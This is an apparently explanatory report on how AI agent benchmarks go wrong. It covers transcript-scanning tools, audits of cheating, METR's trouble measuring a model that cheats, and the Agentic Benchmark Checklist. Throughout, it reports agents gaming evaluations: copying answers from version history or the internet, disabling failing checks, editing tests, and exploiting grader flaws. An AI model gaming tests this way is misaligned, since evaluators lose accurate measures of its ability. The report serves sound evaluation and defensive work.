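| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Open to guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Open to guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
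| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Precision is low for tool failures largely because they are rare. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 11% of transcripts without one. If 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real tool failure, a scanner like this flags 22 of them, along with about 107 of the 970 clean ones. A person has to read nearly six flagged transcripts, on average, to find one real fault. That may be acceptable when the alternative is reading all 1,000, but with so many false flags, the raw flag rate can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

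Many false alarms came from mistaking the intended design of a suite for a fault. In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service suite τ-bench, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary messages from the simulated customer as leaked answers. On CORE-Bench, it often reported missing software as a tool failure, although installing the software is part of the task.

The scanners also found real faults. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was told to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found a later fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the explanatory comments. According to Mohl and colleagues, some of the faults would have been hard to find by reading transcripts at random.

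They treat the performance figures as a lower bound because they did little to optimise the scanners. But the figures may also be too high, because the human graders in the final test could see the scanner's output before choosing a label and may have been influenced by it. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping graders blind to the scanner's results for this reason.

### Cheating in attempts that passed

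UK AISI's readers started with failed attempts, but cheating does the most harm in attempts that pass. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a search for cheating in CAISI's own past evaluations. Three models reviewed each transcript, and each was given a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in its detections from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those with an average rating of at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating.

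Hamin and Edelman give the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. Apart from the 4.8% on the internal version of CVE-Bench described earlier, the rates were small. On Cybench, four attempts (0.3%) passed because the agent had found a flag or a walkthrough online, three with GPT-5 and one with o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks (0.1% of attempts) by looking up newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair. In another 0.2% of attempts, o4-mini passed by gaming the tests. In one of these, a check in the software was failing because of a bug, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

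Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none of the guesses worked. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the original tests before running them. Transcripts, unlike scores, show whether a suite's defences held or no agent tried to cheat. They also give early warning of tricks that a more capable model might get to work.

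CAISI also found that its own instructions were partly at fault. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up "additional vulnerability details" but considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. It rewrote these rules, took its coding evaluations offline and limited internet access in its hacking evaluations to package installation and approved websites. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models. Giving those models the intended solutions helped too, especially for hacking puzzles, where designers hide flags in many different ways.

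Transcripts can also expose mistakes in the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine suites, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. According to Mohl and colleagues' summary, Kapoor and Stroebl searched the logs with Docent, a transcript-analysis tool, using yes-or-no questions in six categories that included tool failures, obstacles in the environment and ignored instructions. They found that a τ-bench scaffold that gives the model worked examples had a bug that leaked data to the agent. They also found flaws in the prompt design for AssistantBench, another suite. A leak in the scaffold is hard to detect from scores because it can raise the results of every model that uses the scaffold.

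In many of the failed attempts in those logs, the agent broke an instruction. This doesn't prove that breaking the instruction caused the failure, since an agent that is already failing may also stop following instructions. To determine the cause, an evaluator would have to find where each attempt first went wrong, or rerun the task with the instruction changed.

Publishing logs lets others repeat such checks when someone discovers a new loophole. After the version-history leak in SWE-bench was discovered, users reviewed the public transcripts to see which leaderboard results it had affected. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The suite's documentation hadn't specified whether agents should have access.

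### One set of attempts, three time horizons

When cheating is rare, an evaluator can discard the affected attempts or count them as failures without changing the score much. But this choice determined the result when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

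METR's time horizon estimate depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, Research & Development World reports. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

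An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks lasting about 16 hours, and it passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours |
| Missing data | 3 of 6 | 71 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours |

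The time horizon is the task length at which the agent's success rate crosses 50%. In the first row, the agent is already below 50% at 16 hours, so its horizon is shorter than that. In the last row, it is still well above 50%, so the estimate has to extend beyond the tested tasks. METR's suite has very little data at that length, since only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

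None of the three rules shows how the agent would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed every task it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it would have passed them all. Leaving those attempts out assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which makes it look too capable if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that leaving them out also discards some of the most informative tasks. Under all three rules, any cheating that METR missed counts as an honest success.

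The choice of rule also changes how models rank. METR's earlier estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it under the first rule and far above it under the last. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which many outside testers don't get, and still could not settle on a figure. To get one, it would need to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks.

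### How many transcripts are enough?

Suppose a fault appears in a share *q* of transcripts, and an evaluator reads *n* of them at random. Each reading misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so all *n* readings miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Ruling out a prevalence *q* of 5% with 95% confidence requires the probability of finding no affected transcripts at that prevalence to be 0.05 or less. That probability is 0.051 after 58 readings and 0.048 after 59. An evaluator who reads 59 random transcripts and finds nothing can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the fault affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. The number of readings needed, *n*, is approximately 3/*q*.

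The calculation assumes a reader who never overlooks the fault. If the reader notices it only a share *r* of the time, *q* becomes *qr* in the formula. Mohl and colleagues use this adjustment to recommend about 75 readings by people, whom they assume to notice 80% of faults, and about 120 by a scanner that notices half. The formula gives these numbers for other prevalences:

| Prevalence to rule out | Perfect reader | Reader who notices 80% | Reader who notices 50% |
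|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,247 | 1,996 |

The first row is roughly B4's refusal rate, and the last is the rate of successful cheating CAISI found on Cybench. Carefully reading a few of B4's transcripts would almost certainly have exposed the refusals. Reading 59 Cybench transcripts without missing anything would have had only a 16% chance of turning up a case of cheating, so CAISI's warning that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour is justified.

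Sampling each model's transcripts separately is also much more likely to reveal a problem in one model than sampling the whole collection. B4 produced one ninth of UK AISI's transcripts, so its refusals made up only about 3.3% of the whole collection. A random sample of ten B4 transcripts would miss these refusals 3% of the time, but ten from the whole collection would miss them 71% of the time, and even 59 would miss them about 14% of the time.

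The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but those from the same task aren't. If a task's environment is missing a file, the file is missing in all ten attempts. Someone who reads 60 transcripts from six tasks has looked at only six environments. It is therefore better to read one attempt from each of many tasks when looking for faults in the suite. Reading several attempts per task is useful for finding faults in a model's behaviour, which can vary between attempts.

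Whether a fault shows up in a sample of transcripts also depends on which models produced them. In CAISI's Cybench comparison, only o3 and GPT-5 managed to pass by finding answers online. A clean sample from older models would have been weak evidence that the loophole was absent, so reviewers have to read transcripts again for each new model.

Measuring how common a fault is takes more work than ruling it out. Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 200 transcripts give a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less when the true rate is below 10%. Estimating a scanner's sensitivity is even harder, because only transcripts that contain the fault are informative. Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten had the fault.

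To reduce this work, they aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each suite, then weighted the results to match the full collection. The unflagged transcripts matter because they include everything the scanner missed. Even so, they confirmed fewer than 100 cases. Their sensitivity estimate for GPT-5.4 on tool failures, 0.74, has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

### What careful readers can still miss

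Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging scanners. Mohl and colleagues' graders often reasonably disagreed about whether something was a fault, and they discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus. In one CVE-Bench attempt, the agent forged a login using a secret key it remembered from training. Both scanners detected this, but neither they nor the human grader could determine with confidence whether using public knowledge broke the rules. More readings wouldn't resolve a case like this, because the suite's designers have to decide what to allow.

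Using two scanner models reduces misses but causes more false alarms. When Mohl and colleagues counted a flag from either model, sensitivity for detecting access to the answer rose from 0.70 with GPT-5.4 alone to 0.75. For detecting unclear answer formats, it rose from 0.45 with the better of the two models to 0.61. Running the same model twice helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

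An evaluator who reads only failed attempts never sees undeserved passes, and so learns about *u* but not *s* in the formula for score errors. Corrections based on that reading will nearly always raise the score, even when the suite's overall score is already too high.

In a transcript, the evaluation harness records the commands an agent ran and the output it received, but the model writes the comments and reasoning around them and may leave things out, so it is risky to treat the two as the same kind of evidence. In the CORE-Bench example, the agent had written that it could perhaps "focus just on step 2", which made the shortcut easy to spot. Another agent could open the same file without comment, but the tool call would still be in the log. A scanner that checks which files an agent opened is therefore more dependable than one that looks for an admission from the agent. CAISI took a similar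 approach when it asked reviewing models to flag every internet search, whatever reason the agent gave.

Scanners can depend heavily on agents' admissions, as Mohl and colleagues found when they planted solutions in some tasks to create practice cases. Every agent in those runs had access to the answer, but the transcripts rarely showed clear use of it. Agents often tried to solve the problem themselves, and sometimes failed. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners nearly always flagged them. Those results are little evidence of how well a scanner would detect an agent that used the answer without mentioning it.

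Some behaviour leaves no tool call in the transcript. For example, an agent that remembers a published solution can write it down without searching, and the transcript will look like fast, competent work. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* can flag an answer that contradicts the reasoning before it, but not an omission shared by both.

When an agent delegates work to other agents, its transcript may not show what they did. *Transect* (2026), a tool built on Scout for very long runs, links each part of its report to the original messages so that a person can check it. One of its scanners classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Checking what they did requires their own tool calls and outputs, so an evaluator has to make sure before the run that the evaluation harness will save them.

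## What do validity checklists for agent benchmarks ask, and what have they found?

To apply a validity checklist, an assessor reads a suite's tasks, its grader code and the paper that introduced it, then answers a fixed set of questions. This can reveal faults that transcripts don't show because no agent has run into them yet. Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) in 2025 and call it the first actionable checklist for agent benchmarks. It breaks task validity and outcome validity into yes-or-no questions.

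To write the checklist, the team collected 78 benchmarks that eight AI companies had used to present new models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They based the checklist on the 17 of these that test agents. Its items draw on good practice in those suites, faults that people had already reported, the team's own experience of building benchmarks, and older research on software testing, such as work on "flaky" tests, which pass or fail at random.

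### What the items ask

*Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, from Daniel Kang's lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, lists 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. A benchmark gets one point for each applicable item it satisfies.

The task-validity items, T.1 to T.10, cover tools, the environment and the implementation. For the web-server task described at the start, they would ask:

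- whether the suite specifies the version of Python and other tools (T.1), whether the web search stays available (T.2), and what the evaluation harness does if it fails (T.3)
- whether files from one attempt are gone before the next (T.4), whether the agent can reach the correct percentage (T.5), and whether anything in the setup can change over time, such as a live website (T.6)
- whether someone has verified the correct percentage (T.7), whether the task is solvable (T.8), and whether a reference solution solves it automatically (T.9)
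- whether an agent could exploit the implementation to pass without doing the task (T.10)

Some of these items are much harder to check than others. An assessor can answer T.1 by reading the prompt, but T.10 requires looking for every possible shortcut, and a "yes" means only that the assessor didn't find one.

The outcome-validity items depend on how the suite grades, so an assessor uses only some of them for any one benchmark.

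| What the grader does | What one of the items asks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the reply for a phrase | Does a reply that lists every possible answer fail? | An agent passes without choosing an answer |
| Asks a model to judge | Is there evidence that the judge is accurate and agrees with people? | The judge accepts wrong answers |
| Runs tests on code | Has anyone measured the quality of the tests, for example how much of the code they run? | Bugs in untested code go unnoticed |
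| Runs code on random inputs | Do the inputs cover all relevant data types, value ranges and memory layouts? | Code that works only on typical inputs passes |
| Compares the final state of a system | Does it also check what should not have changed? | An agent does the task, causes other damage and passes |
| Compares a final answer | Does the instruction specify the format? | Correct answers fail |

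The reporting items, R.1 to R.13, are partly meant for faults that a developer can't avoid. They cover whether the data and evaluation harness are public, whether the developer has estimated the effect of known flaws, and whether the results include confidence intervals, a human baseline and a trivial agent's score.

Estimating the effect of a known flaw is harder than it sounds. As a model of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the results of BIRD, a suite in which agents turn questions into database queries. About 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 tasks were wrong. For the top system, which had scored 74.9%, they calculated a confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4% and a possible rank anywhere from 1st to 13th. They assumed that 11.65% of its passes were undeserved and that 11.65% of its failures should have been passes:

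0.8835 × 0.749 + 0.1165 × 0.251 = 0.691

This requires the system to match wrong reference queries as often as right ones. If it had written correct queries and failed wherever the reference was wrong, its true rate would be 0.749 / 0.8835, or about 85%, assuming those tasks were otherwise typical. The same flaw could therefore make the published score too high or too low, and the calculated interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

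### Ten benchmarks scored

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks that they had chosen to cover a range of abilities and grading methods. Zhu and colleagues published these percentages of applicable items satisfied:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
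| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Some of these shortfalls are minor. MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, lost just one task-validity point, because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. The team's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, puts the result more strongly and describes seven of the ten as containing "shortcuts or impossible tasks", though a missing version number is not a shortcut and doesn't make a task impossible.

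The reporting scores show that developers most often left out statistical significance and results for a trivial agent. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, and only GAIA, a suite for general assistants, reported results for a trivial agent (a search engine). If τ-bench's developers had reported results for an agent that does nothing, they would have exposed the suite's largest fault before anyone else used it.

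### How large the faults were

The scores don't show how far a fault moves an agent's result, so Zhu and colleagues measured several faults directly.

In τ-bench, the grader checks the final state of the database and, on some tasks, searches the reply for required text. A do-nothing agent passes 6% of retail tasks, in addition to the 38% of airline tasks mentioned earlier. Another trivial agent, which replies with the entire contents of the database, also passes some tasks where the required text is copied from the database. It passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. The 40% includes the 38% that the do-nothing agent passes.

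The 38% that Zhu and colleagues call an overestimate of performance is the score of a do-nothing agent, which has no ability, and the error for a real agent may be smaller. According to conference slides by Zhu, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the do-nothing agent. It must therefore have failed some tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, perhaps by granting refunds it should have refused. Those tasks do test something, because an agent that acts wrongly fails them. Subtracting 38 points therefore doesn't correct a τ-bench score, and neither does setting *s* to 0.38 in the formula for score errors, which assumes that faulty tasks accept anything.

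In KernelBench, agents write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The grader runs each kernel on arrays of random numbers and compares the output with that of a reference program. It changes the numbers but not the arrays' shape or layout in memory, so a kernel that reads past the end of an array with a different shape or layout can still pass. Some tasks also have the same answer whatever the input numbers are. One rescales a list of numbers so that they sum to 1 and then takes the average, which depends only on the length of the list. A kernel that ignores the numbers and returns that constant would pass.

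To estimate the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each of the simplest tasks from a collection published by Sakana AI. They asked the model o3-mini to find flaws and write tests for them, checked the tests by hand, and ran them on the whole collection. They concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. In a talk, Kang (2025) instead describes the figure as the share of kernels graded correct that were wrong. If KernelBench had passed 80% of the kernels, the true share of correct kernels would be 49% on the first account and 55% on the second. The figure covers only Sakana AI's kernels, and the kernels counted as wrong include those that fail on a shape or layout the original grader never used. Such a kernel might still suit someone who needs a fast kernel for one fixed shape.

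WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has smaller errors. Asked how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport, an agent answered 45 minutes plus 8 minutes. The correct total was 63 minutes, but the judging model accepted the answer. The judge also accepts an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and a do-nothing agent passes about 4.4% of tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the overall overestimate at 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. (Their summary gives 1.6 as the lower end.)

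In SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance programming jobs, the agent could replace the files used to test its work and score 100% without completing a job. This fault isn't evidence that any published SWE-Lancer score was obtained this way. The paper's abstract gives errors of up to 100% "in relative terms", which must mean relative to the reported score, because an error can't be divided by a true score of zero.

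One of the measured faults was in OSWorld, a suite of desktop tasks. Website changes had broken part of it and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

### Revising CVE-Bench

Kang's group used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, its own suite of attacks on vulnerable web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main repairs.

One flaw in the CVE-Bench grader concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker adds a conditional delay to a database query. If the database pauses, the attacker's guess about the data was right, and repeated guesses can reveal the data. The grader treated the delay command's appearance in the database's log as proof of success. But the log records the whole query, including parts that the database never runs. For example, if a query requires two conditions and the first is false, the database can skip a delay command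 in the second. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. The revised grader instead requires the agent to extract data from a particular column.

The other repair involved attacks where the agent must make the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only that the server had received a request, so the agent could pass by contacting the server directly, since both were on the same container network. The team noticed the problem in trial runs, when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept passing a task that should have required a complex attack. The server now accepts requests only from the web application.

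The team published three figures for the effect of these repairs:

| Figure | What it describes | Tasks changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | Largest fall in success rates after the SQL injection repair | 9 |
| 10% | Largest fall in success rates after the server repair | 3 |
| 33% | Reduction in overestimated performance, from the paper's abstract | Not given |

The 33% appears to be the 32.5% rounded up. If so, the abstract's wording is misleading, because "reduces performance overestimation by 33%" sounds as though a third of the overestimate went away. The blog post also says "up to", which the paper omits, so these figures are the largest reductions, not averages.

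Neither text states whether the falls are absolute or relative. An agent that had scored 40% would drop to 7.5% after an absolute fall of 32.5 points, but to 27% after a relative fall of 32.5%. The number of affected tasks provides a partial check. Nine tasks can lower the score on the whole suite by 32.5 points only if the suite has 27 tasks or fewer, and in a suite of 27 all nine would have to change from a pass to a fail. A relative fall, or one measured only on the affected tasks, is possible in a suite of any size.

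Undeserved passes may also not explain the whole fall. Extracting data from a column is harder than triggering a real delay, so some agents may have carried out a working injection but failed the stricter test. Part of the fall, which was up to 10% on three tasks, could be chance, because agents' results vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues gave no error bars, on the grounds that their experiments had no random element. That is true of a do-nothing agent, but not of a language model attacking a website.

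The repairs are well founded because the team identified exactly how each grader went wrong. The team also found two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one where an agent could open the administrator's page without a password. The new version creates secret keys when it starts, so an agent can't use keys it remembers from training data. The CVE-Bench attempt described earlier, which used a remembered key, shows that this risk is real.

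### How much a checklist score means

ABC gives every item one point regardless of how much damage a fault can do, so its task-validity score can be a poor guide to which suite is most trustworthy. SWE-Lancer scored 80% on task validity, higher than GAIA or WebArena, even though an agent could get full marks without doing any work. GAIA scored 60%, losing points for tool versions, rate limits, error handling and the lack of an automatic reference solution. WebArena scored 40%, although its measured overestimate of agent performance was no more than 5.2 points.

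The overall score also weights items unevenly, because it averages three parts that can have different numbers of applicable items. τ-bench has eight applicable outcome-validity items, but MLE-bench has only one, and failing it would lower MLE-bench's overall score from 94.1 to 60.8. Failing one more reporting item lowers any benchmark's score by only 2.6 points. The individual answers are therefore more useful than the total.

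But some of those answers are inconsistent. WebArena lost the point for having no exploitable vulnerabilities (T.10) because a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of its tasks, yet τ-bench kept that point even though such an agent passes 38% of its airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues recorded the τ-bench fault under outcome validity, but in their summary they use it as the main example of poor task validity. They also criticise WebArena for using a judging model without validating its accuracy, but in the detailed assessment they give it the point for validating the model's accuracy.

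These inconsistencies show that two assessors could score the same benchmark differently, though the faults are still real. The published assessments can't show how often this would happen, because each gives only one answer per item. The checklist's own team contributed all ten assessments, and one member also co-wrote Cybench, which received full marks for both kinds of validity. Having independent assessors score the same benchmarks separately would show how much the scores depend on the assessor.

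A more serious limitation is that many points depend on the description in a benchmark's paper. For example, Cybench got its points for correct answers and solvable tasks because its paper describes how people verified them. Scoring from the paper is quick, but it tests the documentation more than the suite. The Inspect Evals checklist, by contrast, required contributors to run models and analyse the transcripts.

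Later discoveries show that such an assessment can miss problems. SWE-bench Verified received the point for keeping answers away from agents (T.5), but agents later found fixes in the version history inside its environment. Cybench received the same point, and CAISI later found agents passing with answers from the internet, though internet access was arguably CAISI's choice and, unlike the version history, not part of the suite. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley also gamed SWE-bench and GAIA, both of which had received the point for having no exploitable vulnerabilities.

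Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to measure faults that checklist items had flagged, but the assessments include no comparable experiments for items that a benchmark passed. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the checklist's precision (the share of flagged faults that are real) but almost none about its sensitivity (the share of real faults that it flags). To estimate sensitivity, someone could plant known faults in a suite and give it to assessors who haven't been told what the faults are. A checklist built largely from past faults would probably be best at catching similar ones.

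One such gap concerns tools that misreport what they did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found seven defects in the tools of shipped benchmarks. In some, the tool reports a change it didn't make, so an agent can do everything right and still fail. The paper found no category for this fault in the three audit schemes whose categories it could check. ABC wasn't one of those three, but it has the same gap. Its tool items cover versions, availability and error handling, but not whether a tool's reply is true.

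### Checklists with a wider scope

The earlier *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), assessed AI benchmarks in general. ABC draws on it for the item about statistical significance. Most of what ABC adds is specific to agents, such as cleaning up the environment between attempts and protecting the grader from the agent.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and produced a checklist for construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the concept it claims to measure. A suite can satisfy every task and outcome item in ABC and still lack construct validity. For example, the web-server task might work perfectly, with every pass deserved, while its developer presents the score as a measure of "general intelligence", a much broader claim than the score supports.

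ABC touches on this in R.5, which awards a point if the developer clearly states how the tasks relate to the ability being tested. All ten benchmarks received that point. R.5 doesn't require evidence that the explanation is right, so a benchmark with poorly chosen tasks can also earn it.

### Repairs since the assessments

The UIUC Kang Lab released its own patches for τ-bench and OSWorld. The τ-bench patch stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38%. Scores from patched and unpatched versions aren't comparable, so when a patch comes from outside the original team, readers have to find out which version a developer used.

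The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, has repaired most of the tasks it considered faulty and replaced only those it couldn't fix. Its *KernelBench v0.1* credits several outside groups with helping to find problems but doesn't mention ABC, so there is no reason to treat it as a response to the checklist. METR had earlier filtered out 43 tasks, some because their output barely depended on the input. The lab kept some of the tasks METR had flagged, arguing that they reflect how people really use such code. Auditors and maintainers can therefore disagree about whether a task is faulty even when they agree on how it behaves.

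The new version can also draw random numbers from a wider range of distributions if an evaluator switches this option on, but this varies only the values in an array, not its shape or memory layout. It also flags kernels that appear to run faster than the hardware allows. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second. The calculation therefore needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that appears to finish sooner hasn't done all of it. This check catches tricks nobody anticipated, but it misses cheating kernels that take longer than the minimum time. The lab still recommends inspecting high-scoring results by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones.

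Developers have also begun to use ABC while building benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to AGENT4SCI, a set of tasks in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. The team closed shortcuts that a pilot study on unmodified research code had exposed. The final version keeps the test data away from the agent and has a separate agent calculate the score. The team says the main remaining gap is the lack of a human baseline.

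This is again a self-assessment, and it doesn't show that AGENT4SCI has fewer faults than it would have had without the checklist. The pilot runs may have done more than the checklist to reduce faults. Review before release can also miss faults, as the 28 repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed. In a fair test, outsiders would use the same methods to count faults in suites built with and without ABC, and would not know which suites had used it.

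## How do evaluators know that a task can be solved at all?

When every model fails a task, the task may be too hard for them or it may be broken, and the score is zero either way. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task frontier models never pass is usually broken, but its reliability depends on how many sound tasks in the suite are too hard for the models. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are broken. If another 5 are sound but too hard, half of the tasks scoring zero are broken. If 45 are sound but too hard, only a tenth of the tasks scoring zero are broken.

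A few failures are also weak evidence about the model. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. A model with a 39% chance of passing each attempt still has about a 5% chance of failing all six.

Anthropic's rule would have been badly wrong about ARC-AGI-3, a suite of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at release, although members of the public had completed every game. To tell hard tasks from broken ones, evaluators need a reference solution that passes, or a person or later model that solves the task.

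### What a reference solution proves

For the web-server task, the author might write a reference solution, a script that calculates the percentage and saves it where the tests look for it, and then run the grader. If the solution passes, the environment contains what it needs and the grader accepts at least one answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend automating this check. Rerunning it later can reveal task drift. But the author knows where the tests look, so the reference solution passes even if the instruction leaves out the file path.

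A program can pass a task without understanding it. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people had made. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal themselves, which the program never does. Its score proves that the games can be won, but not that a newcomer could figure out how to win them.

If a task has few possible moves, software can search for a solution without the author's help. The foundation's software maps the positions a player can reach from the start of a level and marks those that complete it. On the first level of one game, it calculated that random play wins exactly 1 time in 355. Finding a winning position proves that the level can be won. If the search reaches its time limit first, it doesn't show whether the level can be won. This would usually happen with a software project, where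 the possible commands are endless.

### What a person's success adds

METR used to pay outsiders to submit tasks, and its *Quality Assurance* guidance usually required a person to attempt each one. This tester had to be fairly skilled in the field, could not be the task's author, and could know nothing about the solution except what was in the instruction. The tester also had to work in an environment as close as possible to the agent's. A success shows that the instruction contains enough information for at least one person other than the author to solve the task, which a reference solution can't show.

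A person completing a task doesn't show that an agent could do so within its own limits. METR, for example, encouraged testers to use AI tools and let them stop the clock while a long program ran. Testers could also share the author's payment, which gave them a reason to want the task accepted. Even if one person succeeds, the grader may still reject a different correct solution.

The result also depends on the tester. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave real issues from METR's own code to its maintainers, outside contractors and three AI models. One issue had only a title and a single sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes and got full marks. A contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the fix needed changes before METR could use it.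 The models scored zero in all 15 attempts.

This task would have looked solvable and quick if METR had tested it only on the maintainer. But the maintainer knew the code, and the agents had only what the contractor had. The contractor's result is therefore better evidence about the agents' situation than the maintainer's success, though one result can't prove that the instruction was insufficient.

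### What a later model's success adds

When a model passes a task, it does so with an agent's tools, instructions and limits, so evaluators don't have to account for differences between people and agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that METR had estimated would take over eight hours. It solved four of the 14 reliably and the other ten at least some of the time. If those passes were legitimate, the 14 tasks are solvable, while the remaining five may be hard or broken.

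Someone has to check the transcripts of successful runs, because an agent that exploits a loophole shows only that a passing score is possible, not that the task can be solved. Evidence from successful runs also comes late, which is a serious drawback in a safety test.

Changing the scaffold can have the same effect as using a better model. On one public ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The foundation concludes that models can perceive the games and operate the interface, and that something else makes the games difficult. The result is good evidence of this for that game. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with and without the Duke scaffold, so the evidence that a newcomer can win it still comes from human players.

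### METR's human baselines

METR needs human attempts both to check that tasks can be solved and to measure how long each one takes a person, because its time horizons depend on those durations. Most of its tasks come from HCAST, a suite of 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) reports 563 attempts by 140 people, who connected remotely to the task's container and worked in an environment matched to the agent's.

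According to Kwa and colleagues, the people who attempted the tasks for METR were professionals with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

Many attempts still failed. On the 97 HCAST tasks in the first time-horizon study, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded, or 62%. (The study's main text gives the same 286 successes out of 558 attempts, but there the total includes RE-Bench, a set of seven eight-hour research tasks.)

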